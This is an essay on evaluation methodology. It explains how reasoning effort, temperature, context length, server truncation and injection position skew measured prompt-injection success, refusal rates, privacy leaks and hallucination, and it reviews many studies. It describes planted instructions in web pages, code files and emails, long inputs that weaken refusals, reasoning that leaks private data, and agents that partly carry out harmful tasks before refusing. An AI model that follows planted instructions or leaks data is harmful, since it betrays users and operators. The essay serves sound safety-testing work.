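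Anthropic's *Effort* says that the effort setting on Claude models affects all output tokens, including tool calls as well as reasoning, and that models make fewer and shorter tool calls at lower effort. This can distort an injection test on an agent. Suppose an agent opens the page containing the planted instruction in 60% of runs at low effort and 95% at high effort, and follows the instruction in 20% of the runs that reach it. Attack success is then 12% at low effort and 19% at high effort, even though the agent is equally susceptible once it reads the page. The evaluator should also report the success rate among runs in which the agent opened the page.

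Anthropic describes effort as a behavioural signal, not a strict token budget. Two runs at the same effort level can use different amounts of reasoning and give different answers, so an effort sweep needs repeated runs as much as a temperature sweep does.

If a request leaves effort out, the provider's default applies. These are the defaults for some current and recent models when an evaluator calls them directly:

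| Model | Effort if unset | Lowest amount of reasoning available |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | High | Off, at high effort or below |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | Low; reasoning is always on |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Medium | Off, at high effort or below |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | High | Low; reasoning is always on |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | Low |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Medium | None |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Medium | Minimal |
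| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Medium | Low |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen | High | Low |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | Medium | Low |

Replacing Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 and changing nothing else lowers the default effort from high to medium. Setting both models to high only partly fixes this, because Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* notes that the newer model tends to reason more at the same level. Opus 5.5 also runs a biology safety classifier in addition to the cybersecurity one. A difference in refusal rates could therefore come from the new weights, the default effort, the amount of reasoning at each level or the added classifier. Running both models at several effort levels and recording how many reasoning tokens each uses would help separate the effect of effort from the other causes.

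A request that omits the thinking field runs without reasoning on Opus 4.8 but with reasoning on Opus 5. An evaluator can match the Opus 4.8 condition on Opus 5 by turning reasoning off, but Opus 5.5 rejects requests that do this, so an exact comparison of all three models without reasoning is impossible.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon default to medium reasoning effort, while their "cyber-permissive" versions, for approved defensive security work, default to high. A tester who compares refusals between the ordinary and permissive versions without setting the effort therefore changes the amount of reasoning as well as the safeguards.

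An application can also set its own default effort. Opus 4.7 defaults to high effort through the API, but Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* gives "xhigh" as the default in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Test results from the API may therefore not apply to Claude Code users.

On Claude models, the output limit covers reasoning and reply together, so a limit that suits low effort can cut off the reply at high effort. If a grader counts an empty reply as a refusal, the model will appear to become safer as effort rises. Anthropic suggests starting with a limit of 64,000 tokens for Opus 5 at the two highest effort levels. Larsen's 512-token cap was workable for those open models but could leave a reasoning model with no room to answer.

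### When more reasoning helps, does nothing or hurts

The main experiments on reasoning length and security date from 2025 and cover none of the models in the table above, but they show why an evaluator should expect the effect of reasoning length to vary from test to test.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya, Barak and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) varied the amount of reasoning in two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In some tests, the model solved arithmetic problems while an attacker added text meant to make it give a different number. In others, a model answered factual questions from web pages that contained planted instructions. Attacks generally succeeded less often as reasoning increased, and in many cases their success rate approached zero. The researchers had not trained the models against attacks on these tasks, so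 the improvement came from the additional reasoning alone.

The improvement was weaker for some harmful requests that the rules did not clearly allow or forbid. More reasoning gives a model more chances to find the one right answer to an arithmetic problem, but it cannot settle whether a request is allowed if the policy leaves that open. An attacker can look for wording that the policy does not clearly cover. Larsen's copyright prompts, where the models' labels were least stable, may be ambiguous in this way, though Larsen did not vary reasoning effort.

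The OpenAI researchers also found that an attacker could try to shorten the reasoning or draw the model into long, unproductive reasoning. A high effort setting therefore does not guarantee that the model reasoned usefully before a particular reply.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the finding using smaller open models from the DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and Phi families. They controlled the length of the reasoning by ending it early or making the model continue. Longer reasoning could make these models more robust too, as long as the attacker saw only the final answer. When the attacker could also read the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

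Longer reasoning text gives protected information more places to appear. If each reasoning token had an independent 0.01% chance of starting a disclosure, a 1,000-token reasoning text would contain at least one disclosure about 10% of the time, and a 10,000-token text about 63% of the time. Real tokens are not independent, so these percentages only illustrate the effect.

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri, Puerto and colleagues (2025) found both effects when they tested reasoning models as personal assistants with access to private user data. With a larger reasoning budget, the models were more cautious about private data in their final answers but disclosed more of it in their reasoning. Increasing reasoning effort could therefore lower a leak rate that counts only final answers and raise one that also counts the reasoning.

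Which rate matters depends on who can read the reasoning. By default, Opus 5.5 returns reasoning blocks without their text, and those blocks now include the short notes it writes between tool calls, which Opus 5 returned as ordinary text. A script that searches an agent's visible text for a secret could therefore find fewer leaks on Opus 5.5 only because the interface no longer returns the notes. An operator can choose a setting that displays them, and a leak test should use the same display setting as the product.

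The evidence on invented facts is also mixed. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) varied how long models reasoned about factual questions. Longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy, and in many cases it produced more false answers. When false answers did become rarer, it was often because the model declined to answer more questions, not because it recalled facts better. Other models, when they reasoned longer, attempted questions they had previously left unanswered and got many of them wrong. An effort sweep on factual questions should therefore count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

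## Hallucination across temperatures, context lengths and models

Evaluators who run open-weight models themselves can still set the temperature. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) varied model, input length and temperature in one experiment. The 35 open-weight models, with 1 billion to 480 billion parameters, answered questions about a collection of business documents. Roig ran them at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, eight times per setting. All 35 models ran with inputs of about 32K tokens, 26 with about 128K and 11 with about 200K. Roig repeated many of the runs on chips from different makers, for a total of 4,264 runs and 172 billion tokens.

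### How the test detects an invented answer

Many hallucination tests need a person or a judge model to decide whether an answer is true. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) avoids this by creating the facts before the documents. A program fills a database with people, properties, dates and amounts, then uses templates to turn the records into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The same sales agent can appear in all three kinds of document with consistent details. No language model writes any of the text, and a new random seed produces a collection that no model can have seen in training.

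Some questions ask for a fact from one document, such as the rent in a particular lease. Others require combining several documents, such as adding up all the rents one landlord receives. The rest have no answer, such as a question about the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause, or about a person whose name comes from the same pool as the real ones but appears in none of the documents. The correct reply to these is "Unknown" or "N/A", and a script checks the model's reply against the database. Any amount or date a model gives for a nonexistent person must be invented.

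The fabrication rate can be unreliable when a test has few unanswerable questions. In Roig's 2025 run, only about 11 of the 110 questions at 32K had no answer, and Qwen3 Next 80B invented answers to them 40.9% of the time. In the 2026 run, its rate was 7.0%. Part of the drop may come from reporting each model at a favourable temperature, but the number of questions probably matters more. Asking 11 questions eight times each gives 88 replies, but one question that a model always gets wrong adds 9 percentage points to its rate. The 2026 percentages at 32K are consistent with 126 unanswerable questions. On that count, GLM 4.5's rate of 1.19%, the lowest of all 35 models, would be 12 invented answers in 1,008 replies.

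### How much each factor changes accuracy

| Factor | Comparison | Difference in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Best and worst of 35 models at 32K | 72.6 points |
| Input length | 32K and 128K, 26 models | Median loss of 10.4 points |
| Input length | 32K and 200K, 11 models | Mean loss of 23.9 points |
| Temperature | Best and worst temperature for the same model at 32K | Median of about 2 points |
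| Hardware | NVIDIA and AMD chips, 7 models at 32K and temperature 0 | Mean of 0.6 points |

The first row compares two extreme models, one with only 1 billion parameters, while the other rows give typical values. A fairer measure of the effect of model choice is the range for the middle half of the 35 models, which runs from 66.0% to 90.2%. This 24.2-point range is still about twelve times the typical effect of temperature. Some models are much more sensitive to temperature than the median, with accuracy varying by 8.8 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.9 points for Llama 3.1 405B.

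The effect of context length also varied widely between models. GLM 4.7 lost 3.2 points between 32K and 128K, and Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3. Only Llama 3.2 1B improved, by 3.8 points, but it started from 24.8% and the gain may well be noise.

As the input grew from 32K to 200K tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 81.7% on single-document questions and from 93.1% to 60.7% on questions that combine documents. A longer input contains more documents, so the combined questions can involve more items to find and add up. That would be harder at any length and may explain some of the larger drop.

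Fabrication rose less than accuracy fell between 32K and 128K. Each model's lowest fabrication rate across temperatures rose in 19 of 26 models, with a median change of about 4 points, while accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 points. Roig attributes much of the overall decline to fabrication, but the published scores imply that unanswerable questions make up only about a third of the 32K test. If the share is similar at 128K, a 4-point rise in fabrication accounts for little more than 1 point of the accuracy loss. Most of the decline in a typical model would then come from failing to find or combine facts that are in the documents.

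GLM 4.6's lowest fabrication rate rose from 7.0% at 32K to 13.8% at 128K and 69.5% at 200K, where it was the worst of the 11 models. Qwen3 Next 80B had the same rate at 32K but reached only 10.3% at 200K, the best result at that length. A test at 32K alone could not have distinguished the two models.

Llama 3.1 8B's fabrication rate fell from 40.0% to 32.2% as context length increased from 32K to 128K, but its overall accuracy also fell, from 54.1% to 44.2%. The model may just have replied "Unknown" more often, including when the context contained the answer.

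Changing the hardware had the smallest effect. Accuracy on NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI300X differed by 0.24 to 0.94 points. Fabrication rates differed by up to 2.6 points, but two servers with the same NVIDIA chips also differed by 2.4 points on one model. Intel's Gaudi3, which Roig tested on fewer models, gave similar results.

DeepSeek V3.1 was an exception at 32K. On the AMD servers its fabrication rate was 14.38% at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.7, while on the NVIDIA servers it rose gradually with temperature from 6.35% to 8.43%. Roig suspects the inference software, which was about two months older on the AMD servers. The identical rates could also mean that the temperature setting didn't reach the sampler.

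### Finding facts and declining to invent them

A model can be good at finding facts and still invent them often. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B answered 91.5% and 90.2% of single-document questions correctly at 32K, each at its best temperature, but their lowest fabrication rates were 3.4% and 49.5%. The two models would score nearly the same on a benchmark with only answerable questions, yet Llama 3.1 70B would invent an answer about half the time if a user asked about a clause that wasn't in the document. Llama 4 Maverick found 96.7% of the facts and invented answers to 28.1% of the unanswerable questions.

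Neither a model's size nor its family reliably predicts how often it invents information, though Roig concludes that family is the better predictor. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the lowest rates were 40.0% at 8 billion parameters, 49.5% at 70 billion and 26.5% at 405 billion. The Qwen3 models ranged from 7.0% to 57.4%. Three successive GLM versions got worse at 32K, from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 7.0% for 4.6 and 16.3% for 4.7. DeepSeek improved from 26.5% for V3 to 6.4% for V3.1. An operator who upgrades to a new version therefore needs to repeat the test.

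### Whether a higher temperature reduces invention

Roig reports that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for the majority of models, based on a count over 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware. The lowest fabrication rate came at a temperature of 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0 in 48 combinations and at 0 in the other 42.

The 48 to 42 split is close to even, but it compares the best of three results at higher temperatures with a single result at 0. If the four results varied only by chance, temperature 0 would be best in about a quarter of the combinations, or 22 to 23 of them. It was best in nearly twice as many, which if anything favours temperature 0. The same count could also arise if raising the temperature steadily increased invention in some models and reduced it in others, since 0 would then be best for the first group and 1.0 for the second. The count cannot distinguish these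 explanations, and it includes many models more than once. A better test would compare each model's average rates at 0 and 1.0 and report the uncertainty.

The temperature formula shows why raising the temperature could either increase or reduce hallucination. Suppose a question has no answer and the model can reply with "Unknown" or an invented name. In the first case below, at temperature 1, one invented name has a 90% probability, eight others have 1% each and "Unknown" has 2%. In the second, also at temperature 1, forty invented names have 2% each and "Unknown" has 20%.

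| Temperature | Chance of an invented name, one strong favourite | Chance of an invented name, no favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Over 99.9% | 28.6% |
| 1 | 98.0% | 80.0% |
| 1.5 | 94.6% | 89.6% |

In the first case, the model's most likely answer is wrong, so lowering the temperature makes the error more likely. Raising it hardly helps, because most of the probability taken from that answer goes to other invented names. At a temperature of 1.5, the model gives one of those other names 27% of the time and "Unknown" only 5%. No temperature can fix this error, because dividing the scores by the temperature doesn't change their order. In the second case, "Unknown" is the most likely single reply, although the invented names are more likely in total, so greedy decoding never produces an invented name.

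### Endless repetition at temperature 0

Roig's data give a much clearer result on replies that never end. A model sometimes starts repeating a phrase and continues until it reaches the output limit. Roig counted replies cut off at that limit, which is a reasonable measure here because the questions call for short answers. At 32K most models had almost none. On longer inputs the problem was more common, and it was worst at temperature 0:

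| Model | Input length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128K | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 200K | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 200K | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6 | 200K | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7 | 200K | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

Roig lists ten combinations of model and context length with notable rates of endless replies. All ten had lower rates at temperature 1.0 than at 0, and in eight the rate fell with every increase in temperature. This is far more convincing than the 48-to-42 split, although Roig chose the ten because they showed the problem. The headline ratio comes from GLM 4.7, whose rate was 48 times as high at temperature 0 as at 1.0, but the difference is only about 2.5 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio is about 7 and the difference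 is 12 points.

Loops probably occur because greedy decoding has to choose a repeated phrase again once it becomes the most likely continuation, and each repetition can make the next one more likely. Sampling gives the model a chance to leave the loop. If that chance were 2% on each pass, the model would escape within 100 passes about 87% of the time. Google's documentation for Gemini 3 similarly warns that setting the temperature below 1.0 can cause looping.

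Endless replies, like replies cut off at high reasoning effort, can be mistaken for refusals. If a grader instead counted them as errors on unanswerable questions, the measured fabrication rate at temperature 0 would be higher, which might explain some of the cases where a higher temperature seemed to reduce fabrication. Recording cut-off replies as a separate outcome avoids both mistakes.

### Conversations and code without supplied documents

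Models also invent facts when they answer from what they learned in training. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this in conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation began with one of 950 prepared questions, and a second model wrote two follow-up questions. The model under test had to cite a source for its factual claims. A judge then searched the web, read the cited source where possible and checked whether the source existed and supported the claim. For programming, the judge looked for packages, imports and functions that do not exist.

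Temperature had almost no effect on the average hallucination rate in the two models that Fan and colleagues checked. GLM-4.7 hallucinated in 77.1% of cases at temperature 0, 77.2% at 0.6 and 77.5% at 1.0. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 60.0% at 0 and 59.6% at 1.0. Rates for individual subjects varied more. For example, GLM-4.7's rate on legal questions was 67.7%, 64.6% and 69.4% at the same three temperatures. Claims from the same conversation are not independent, so changes of that size are hard to tell from noise.

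These rates are not comparable with Roig's because Fan and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination if any detail of the citation is wrong or the source supports only part of the claim, so a mostly accurate answer can still fail. The judge's decisions about whether a source supported a claim matched those of human reviewers 87.9% of the time.

Model choice and web search affected hallucination rates far more than temperature did. Without search, rates ranged from 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning to 85.1% for GPT-5 nano. Search cut Opus 4.5's rate from 60.0% to 30.2%. On legal questions, reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 46.4% to 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, while Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three levels tested.

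Hallucination rates generally rose in later turns, except in programming. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later. A model can therefore copy its own mistakes from the conversation history, which Roig's single-question tests cannot detect.

Fan and colleagues also ran a short test comparing made-up artworks and research papers with real but obscure ones. Models declined to answer more often about the made-up items and made more errors about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that models have learned just enough about obscure items to attempt a guess. If so, a test that uses only made-up items could underestimate how often models invent details about real ones.

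Invented software packages are a security risk because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) studied this in Rust, where packages are called crates. Six models wrote code for 2,794 tasks, and a script compared every crate name in the code with a list of real ones. Of the 48,494 crate references, 22.2% were not on the list, with rates ranging from 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.9% for Claude 4 Opus.

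The researchers also ran four models at several temperatures. Differences between models were statistically significant (p = 0.017), but differences between temperatures were not (p = 0.49). They contrast this with earlier work on Python and JavaScript, where higher temperatures often led to more invented packages. The kind of error may explain the difference. About 45% of the invalid Rust names were real parts of the standard library that the code treated as separate crates, and different models often made the same mistake. This resembles the case where one wrong answer is much more likely than any other answer, and temperature has little effect.

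Errors in how the script extracted names are another possible explanation. The ten most common "invented" names include "trefcell", "tu32" and "thashset", which are real Rust type names with a "t" in front. The extra "t" looks more like part of a leftover tab character than something a model wrote. Valid Rust code can also use a standard-library name on its own after importing it, so a script that doesn't track imports could count real names as invented. Such errors would raise the measured rate for every model at every temperature and make real differences harder to see.

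The hallucination rate of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B was also surprisingly stable, staying between 20.65% and 21.10% from temperature 0 to 5. At temperature 5, even a token with a score lead of 8 is only about five times as likely as its rival, so unrestricted sampling should produce garbled code. Probably either top-k or top-p sampling removed the unlikely tokens, or the temperature setting did not take effect. The study therefore gives only weak evidence that temperature does not matter for Rust.

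### Newer frontier models

The most recent results for leading hosted models come from a factual recall test that *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced to measure whether a model declines to answer when it does not know. Most benchmarks give no credit for declining, so guessing can only raise a model's score. This test adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts a point for a wrong one, and gives zero for declining. A model with probability p of being right gains 2p − 1 points on average by answering, so guessing raises its expected score only when p is above 50%.

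The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals to guess. Two models can therefore give almost the same number of wrong answers but have very different rates. On 100 questions, a model that answers 90 correctly and 10 wrongly has a rate of 100%, while a model that answers 10 correctly, gets 9 wrong and declines 81 has a rate of 10%.

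The evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs the test and released a revised version in October 2026. On its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting answers the most questions correctly, 79%. Its net score of 67 implies that it gives wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, or roughly 57% of those it does not get right. Lowering the effort from "max" to "high" reduces its accuracy only to 77% and its net score to 64.

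Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%, so a low rate does not indicate broad knowledge. The 4% rate is still a large change for Google's models. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro on the original version of the test. The revised version removed questions that most models already answered correctly. Those questions contribute little to a rate based on responses that were not correct, so the revision is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

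Hallucination rates can be misleading without accuracy, as two Anthropic models show. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 63.6% for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 also answered more questions correctly, 67.2% against 65.4%. Wrong answers as a share of all questions rose only from about 22.0% to 23.8%, which cancels the gain in correct answers and leaves the net scores level.

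Some of these scores also combine answers from two models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks in its wider set of benchmarks, mostly scientific questions, to Claude Opus 4.8. The leaderboard entries for Fable 5.2 also have this fallback switched on.

AA-Omniscience gives models no documents, and Roig tested no proprietary models. Neither can show whether the fabrication rate of Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 would stay nearly steady over a 200K input, as Qwen3 Next's did, or rise sharply, as GLM 4.6's did. An operator who wants to use either model on long documents would have to ask it unanswerable questions about documents of that length and measure how often it fabricates an answer.

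## Context length, position and refusal

Long inputs can also change whether a model refuses a harmful request or follows an instruction planted in a document. To measure this, an evaluator first has to know how much of the input reached the model. "Context window" can mean three different lengths. The advertised window is the maximum the developer states. The configured window is the maximum a particular server accepts, which may be much lower. The usable length is how much text the model can handle before its results on a given task get worse, and only testing can establish it. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) found that Grok 4 Fast, which has an advertised window of 2 million tokens, lost much of its ability to carry out simple tasks between 50K and 100K tokens.

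### How a server can cut off the test

Three common programs for running models locally have different defaults, according to Ollama's *Context length*, Debian's *llama-server* manual page (for llama.cpp) and the documentation of vLLM:

| Software | Configured window if the operator sets none | Default response to a longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 4K tokens with under 24 GiB of GPU memory, 32K with 24 to 48 GiB, 256K with 48 GiB or more | Shortens the prompt and answers |
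| llama.cpp | The model's maximum, or less if memory is short, but at least 4,096 tokens | Returns an error |
| vLLM | The maximum in the model's configuration file | Returns an error |

These defaults change between versions. Ollama's default was 2,048 tokens until version 0.6.7 raised it to 4,096, and its FAQ still gives 4,096 for every machine. An older llama.cpp server also defaulted to 4,096.

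Ollama's behaviour is the riskiest for a security test because the evaluator still gets a normal-looking reply. Source code from an earlier version drops the oldest messages first, keeps the system messages and the latest message, and records the cut only in a debug log. If the remaining messages are still too long, Ollama cuts tokens from the prompt. A user's log from October 2025 in *Ollama truncating input prompt context size* shows a 4,339-token prompt being cut to fit a 4,096-token limit. Ollama kept the first 4 tokens and apparently removed the next 243, which is where a system prompt normally sits. The user reported that the model lost its instructions and hallucinated. They had set the limit to 8,192 in the application that called Ollama, but the server seems never to have received that value.

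Suppose an evaluator sends a harmful request with 8K, 32K and 100K tokens of filler to a server with a 4K window, all in one message. If the request comes after the filler, the model reads the request and slightly under 4K tokens of filler in all three runs, probably without the system prompt. The evaluator would conclude that length has no effect. If the request comes before the filler, the model never sees it, so it never complies and appears perfectly safe. An injection near the start of a long document would also be cut off, so its attack success rate would be zero.

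An evaluator can check for shortened prompts by comparing the prompt_eval_count field in each Ollama response with the token count of the full prompt after the chat template has been applied. If prompt_eval_count stops rising as the prompts get longer, the server is probably cutting them. In a bug report, surajyadav91 described a count that stayed at 1,026 whatever the length of the prompt. The "ollama ps" command shows the configured context window. Switching off both the "truncate" and "shift" request fields, documented in Ollama's *Package api*, should produce an error instead of a shortened prompt.

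vLLM can shorten prompts too, but only if the request asks for it. According to *Does vLLM support token truncation?*, it then keeps the last tokens, so the system prompt is the first thing to go. Its length limit covers the prompt and the reply together.

Context overflow errors can also lower the measured rate of successful attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models on web pages that contained planted instructions and were supplied in several formats. The models followed the instructions in 3.9% of cases when they read plain text, 1.1% when they read HTML and 0.2% when they read the raw server response. HTML and raw responses are much longer and overflowed some models' context windows, so those models often failed before producing a usable answer. The two lower rates therefore do not necessarily show resistance.

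### Refusals in long agent tasks

Hadeliya and colleagues used AgentHarm, a benchmark in which an agent works through a task with simulated tools. Its public test set has 44 basic tasks in eight categories, such as fraud and disinformation, plus harmless tasks for comparison. A rubric scores each run from 0 to 1, for example by checking whether the agent called the right tools in the right order, and a judge model labels refusals. The researchers chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that poor planning would affect the results less.

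They then added up to 200K tokens of padding, and up to 800K in one test. The padding was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles on the task's category, or descriptions of other tasks that the agent was told to ignore. It went either between the system prompt and the task or directly after the task. The table shows the results for random tokens placed after the task:

| Model | Advertised window | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Task scores as padding grew |
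|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1M | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Harmless fell from 80% to 40%; harmful fell to about a third |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2M | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% | Harmless fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128K | Fell slightly, then jumped near the window's limit | Harmless fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400K | Stayed very high | Harmful was low throughout |

The paper's two figures for Grok 4 Fast differ. In the abstract, the rate falls to about 10% at 200K tokens, but in the results section it falls to half its original level, which would be about 40%. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its size. The lengths given for DeepSeek also need caution, because the paper reports results at 200K tokens of padding but lists a context window of only 128K for that model. The researchers tested GPT-5 only up to 150K tokens, and only up to 10K on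 the harmless tasks.

GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose at first as the context grew, but it was lower at 800K tokens than at 200K. Its task scores were even lower at 800K than at 200K.

### Separating refusal from lost ability

An agent completes a harmful task only if it does not refuse and is able to do the work. If r is the refusal rate and a is the average score on tasks it does not refuse, the harmful-task score is roughly

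H = (1 − r) · a

A lower H can therefore come from more refusals, less ability or both. Suppose H falls from 60% to 20% as the input grows. If the score on matching harmless tasks stays at 80%, the model has probably become more selective. If the harmless score falls from 80% to 27%, lost ability could explain the entire change, because both scores have fallen to about a third of their original values.

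GPT-4.1-nano's drop comes from both refusals and lost ability. The share of harmful tasks it did not refuse fell from about 95% to about 60%, which alone would multiply H by 0.63. Its harmless score halved. If its ability on harmful tasks also halved, H would fall to 0.63 × 0.5, or about 32% of its original value, close to the threefold drop that Hadeliya and colleagues report. On these rough figures, lost ability accounts for somewhat more of the drop than refusals do. The calculation ignores partial credit for tasks that the model refused midway, and refusals could also explain some of the drop in the harmless score.

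Neither a refusal rate nor a harmful-task score is enough to tell whether long inputs make a model more dangerous. With longer inputs, Grok 4 Fast refused less often, which suggests it had become more dangerous, but it also scored lower on harmful tasks, which suggests the opposite. The most likely explanation is that it had stopped working properly, since it could no longer complete harmless tasks at 200K tokens either.

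Evaluators should also record refusals on the harmless tasks, to check whether the model is refusing more readily in general. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals in their tests.

Filters applied by the companies that hosted the models may also have contributed. The researchers accessed the models through OpenAI and OpenRouter and could not separate the models' refusals from the effects of any such filters. A filter might react to 100K random tokens differently from the model. Running the downloadable weights of DeepSeek-V3.1 on a private server would remove this uncertainty for one of the four models.

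Most refusals came straight after the task description, but in a small share the agent called at least one tool first. That share grew with longer inputs, especially for Grok 4 Fast. An agent that searches for private information and then declines to post it still counts as having refused, even though it has already done part of the harmful task.

### Harmful requests about long documents

Padding tests use text that the model can ignore, whereas *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) pairs each harmful request with documents that the request is about. Lu, Cheng and colleagues ran its 1,543 cases, which average 5,424 words, on 16 models from the generation of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 8B gave safe replies to 74.2% of the requests on their own but 13.4% with the documents. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rates were 89.9% and 77.7%.

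Part of that gap comes from the scoring. With a document, each model answered twice, once with the request before the text and once with it after, and both replies had to be safe. A model with an independent 89.9% chance of replying safely in each position would pass both only 80.8% of the time, which could explain most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's drop. The same calculation gives 55% for Llama 3.1 8B, far above its actual 13.4%, so the documents must have had a large effect on that model.

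In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues varied the length of the text. They took 200 cases with more than 8,000 words of text, divided the text into 100-word passages and had GPT-4o mini rate how relevant each passage was to the harmful topic. They then built shorter versions from the most relevant passages. The safety rates of the Llama 3.1 models fell steadily as the text grew. The rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini fell sharply with the first 500 words and then changed little.

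Lu and colleagues suggest that the relevance of the context matters more than its length for the GPT-4o models. Another of their experiments, which supports this, paired 400 requests with random words, documents on other topics or the original documents, keeping the length the same for each request. All four models were least safe with the original documents, although the differences were small for the Llama models.

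The most relevant passages went in first, so longer versions also contained a larger share of less relevant text. For the GPT-4o models, a harmful effect of length and a helpful effect of lower relevance could have cancelled each other out, leaving the line flat. The drop at the start is also hard to interpret. A request to summarise or rewrite a document makes little sense without one, so some replies may have been safe only because the model had no document to work on.

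Lost ability is less likely to explain the results here than in the agent tests, because a confused or irrelevant reply would usually count as safe. The steady decline in the Llama models is therefore better evidence that longer inputs weaken safety than a fall in harmful-task scores would be.

In 2024, researchers reported that filling a long input with examples of harmful behaviour could weaken refusals. Later experiments found that ordinary documents and even random words can also change refusals.

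### Length and position in injection tests

Longer surrounding text could make a planted instruction either less or more effective. The instruction makes up a smaller share of the input, so the model may fail to follow it, but the operator's own instructions may also have less influence if they are far away.

The best design for measuring this keeps everything else the same. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) started with short question-answering passages and had GPT-5.4-mini write 1,500 to 2,000 words of related text on each side of the sentence containing the answer. This produced 694 pairs, each with a short version and one of about 4,000 words. The study tested Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 30B with several defences against injection. Existing defences lost either accuracy or security on the longer versions. The paper's own filter, which passes on only the sentences most relevant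 to the user's question, kept attack success at or below 3.31% on long inputs when the attacker did not adapt to it.

Pairing makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose 40 of the 694 attacks succeed only in the long version, 20 succeed only in the short one, and the overall success rate is around 30%. The two success rates differ by 2.9 points. If the evaluator treats the two versions as separate samples, the 95% margin of error is about 4.8 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Comparing the two versions of each attack reduces the margin to about 2.2 points.

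*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested injections in papers, résumés, code changes and email threads, with inputs from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. MetaSecAlign 8B, a model fine-tuned to resist injection, has attack success rates near 0% on earlier benchmarks with short inputs, but a simple attack on it succeeded 100% of the time in the synthetic paper reviews. The paper attributes the difference to length, but the task and the attacker's goal also changed. Even among long inputs, success can vary widely by task. Against unprotected Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of attack succeeded on 100% of the papers but only 33% of the code changes and 25% of the email threads.

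Liu and colleagues also moved the planted text within the documents and found that attacks stayed effective whether it was at the beginning, middle or end. Each task has 100 synthetic cases, so the 95% margin of error on a success rate is up to about 9.6 points, and the test could miss a modest effect of position.

Evidence from agents is less clear. *Divide and Inject* (2026) measured attack success with 2K, 4K, 8K and 16K tokens of filler. The average was highest at 8K, and the pattern differed between environments. A test at only two of these lengths could therefore show attack success rising or falling with length, depending on which two were chosen.

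*Where You Inject Matters* (2026) compared the lengths of 15 files in coding projects with how often GPT-5.4 followed instructions planted in them. The model followed the instructions slightly less often in longer files, with a rank correlation of −0.34 (p = 0.22), and the paper concludes that length is unlikely to be a major factor. Fifteen files are too few to establish that, because the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.2, which includes both a strong negative relationship and a weak positive one.

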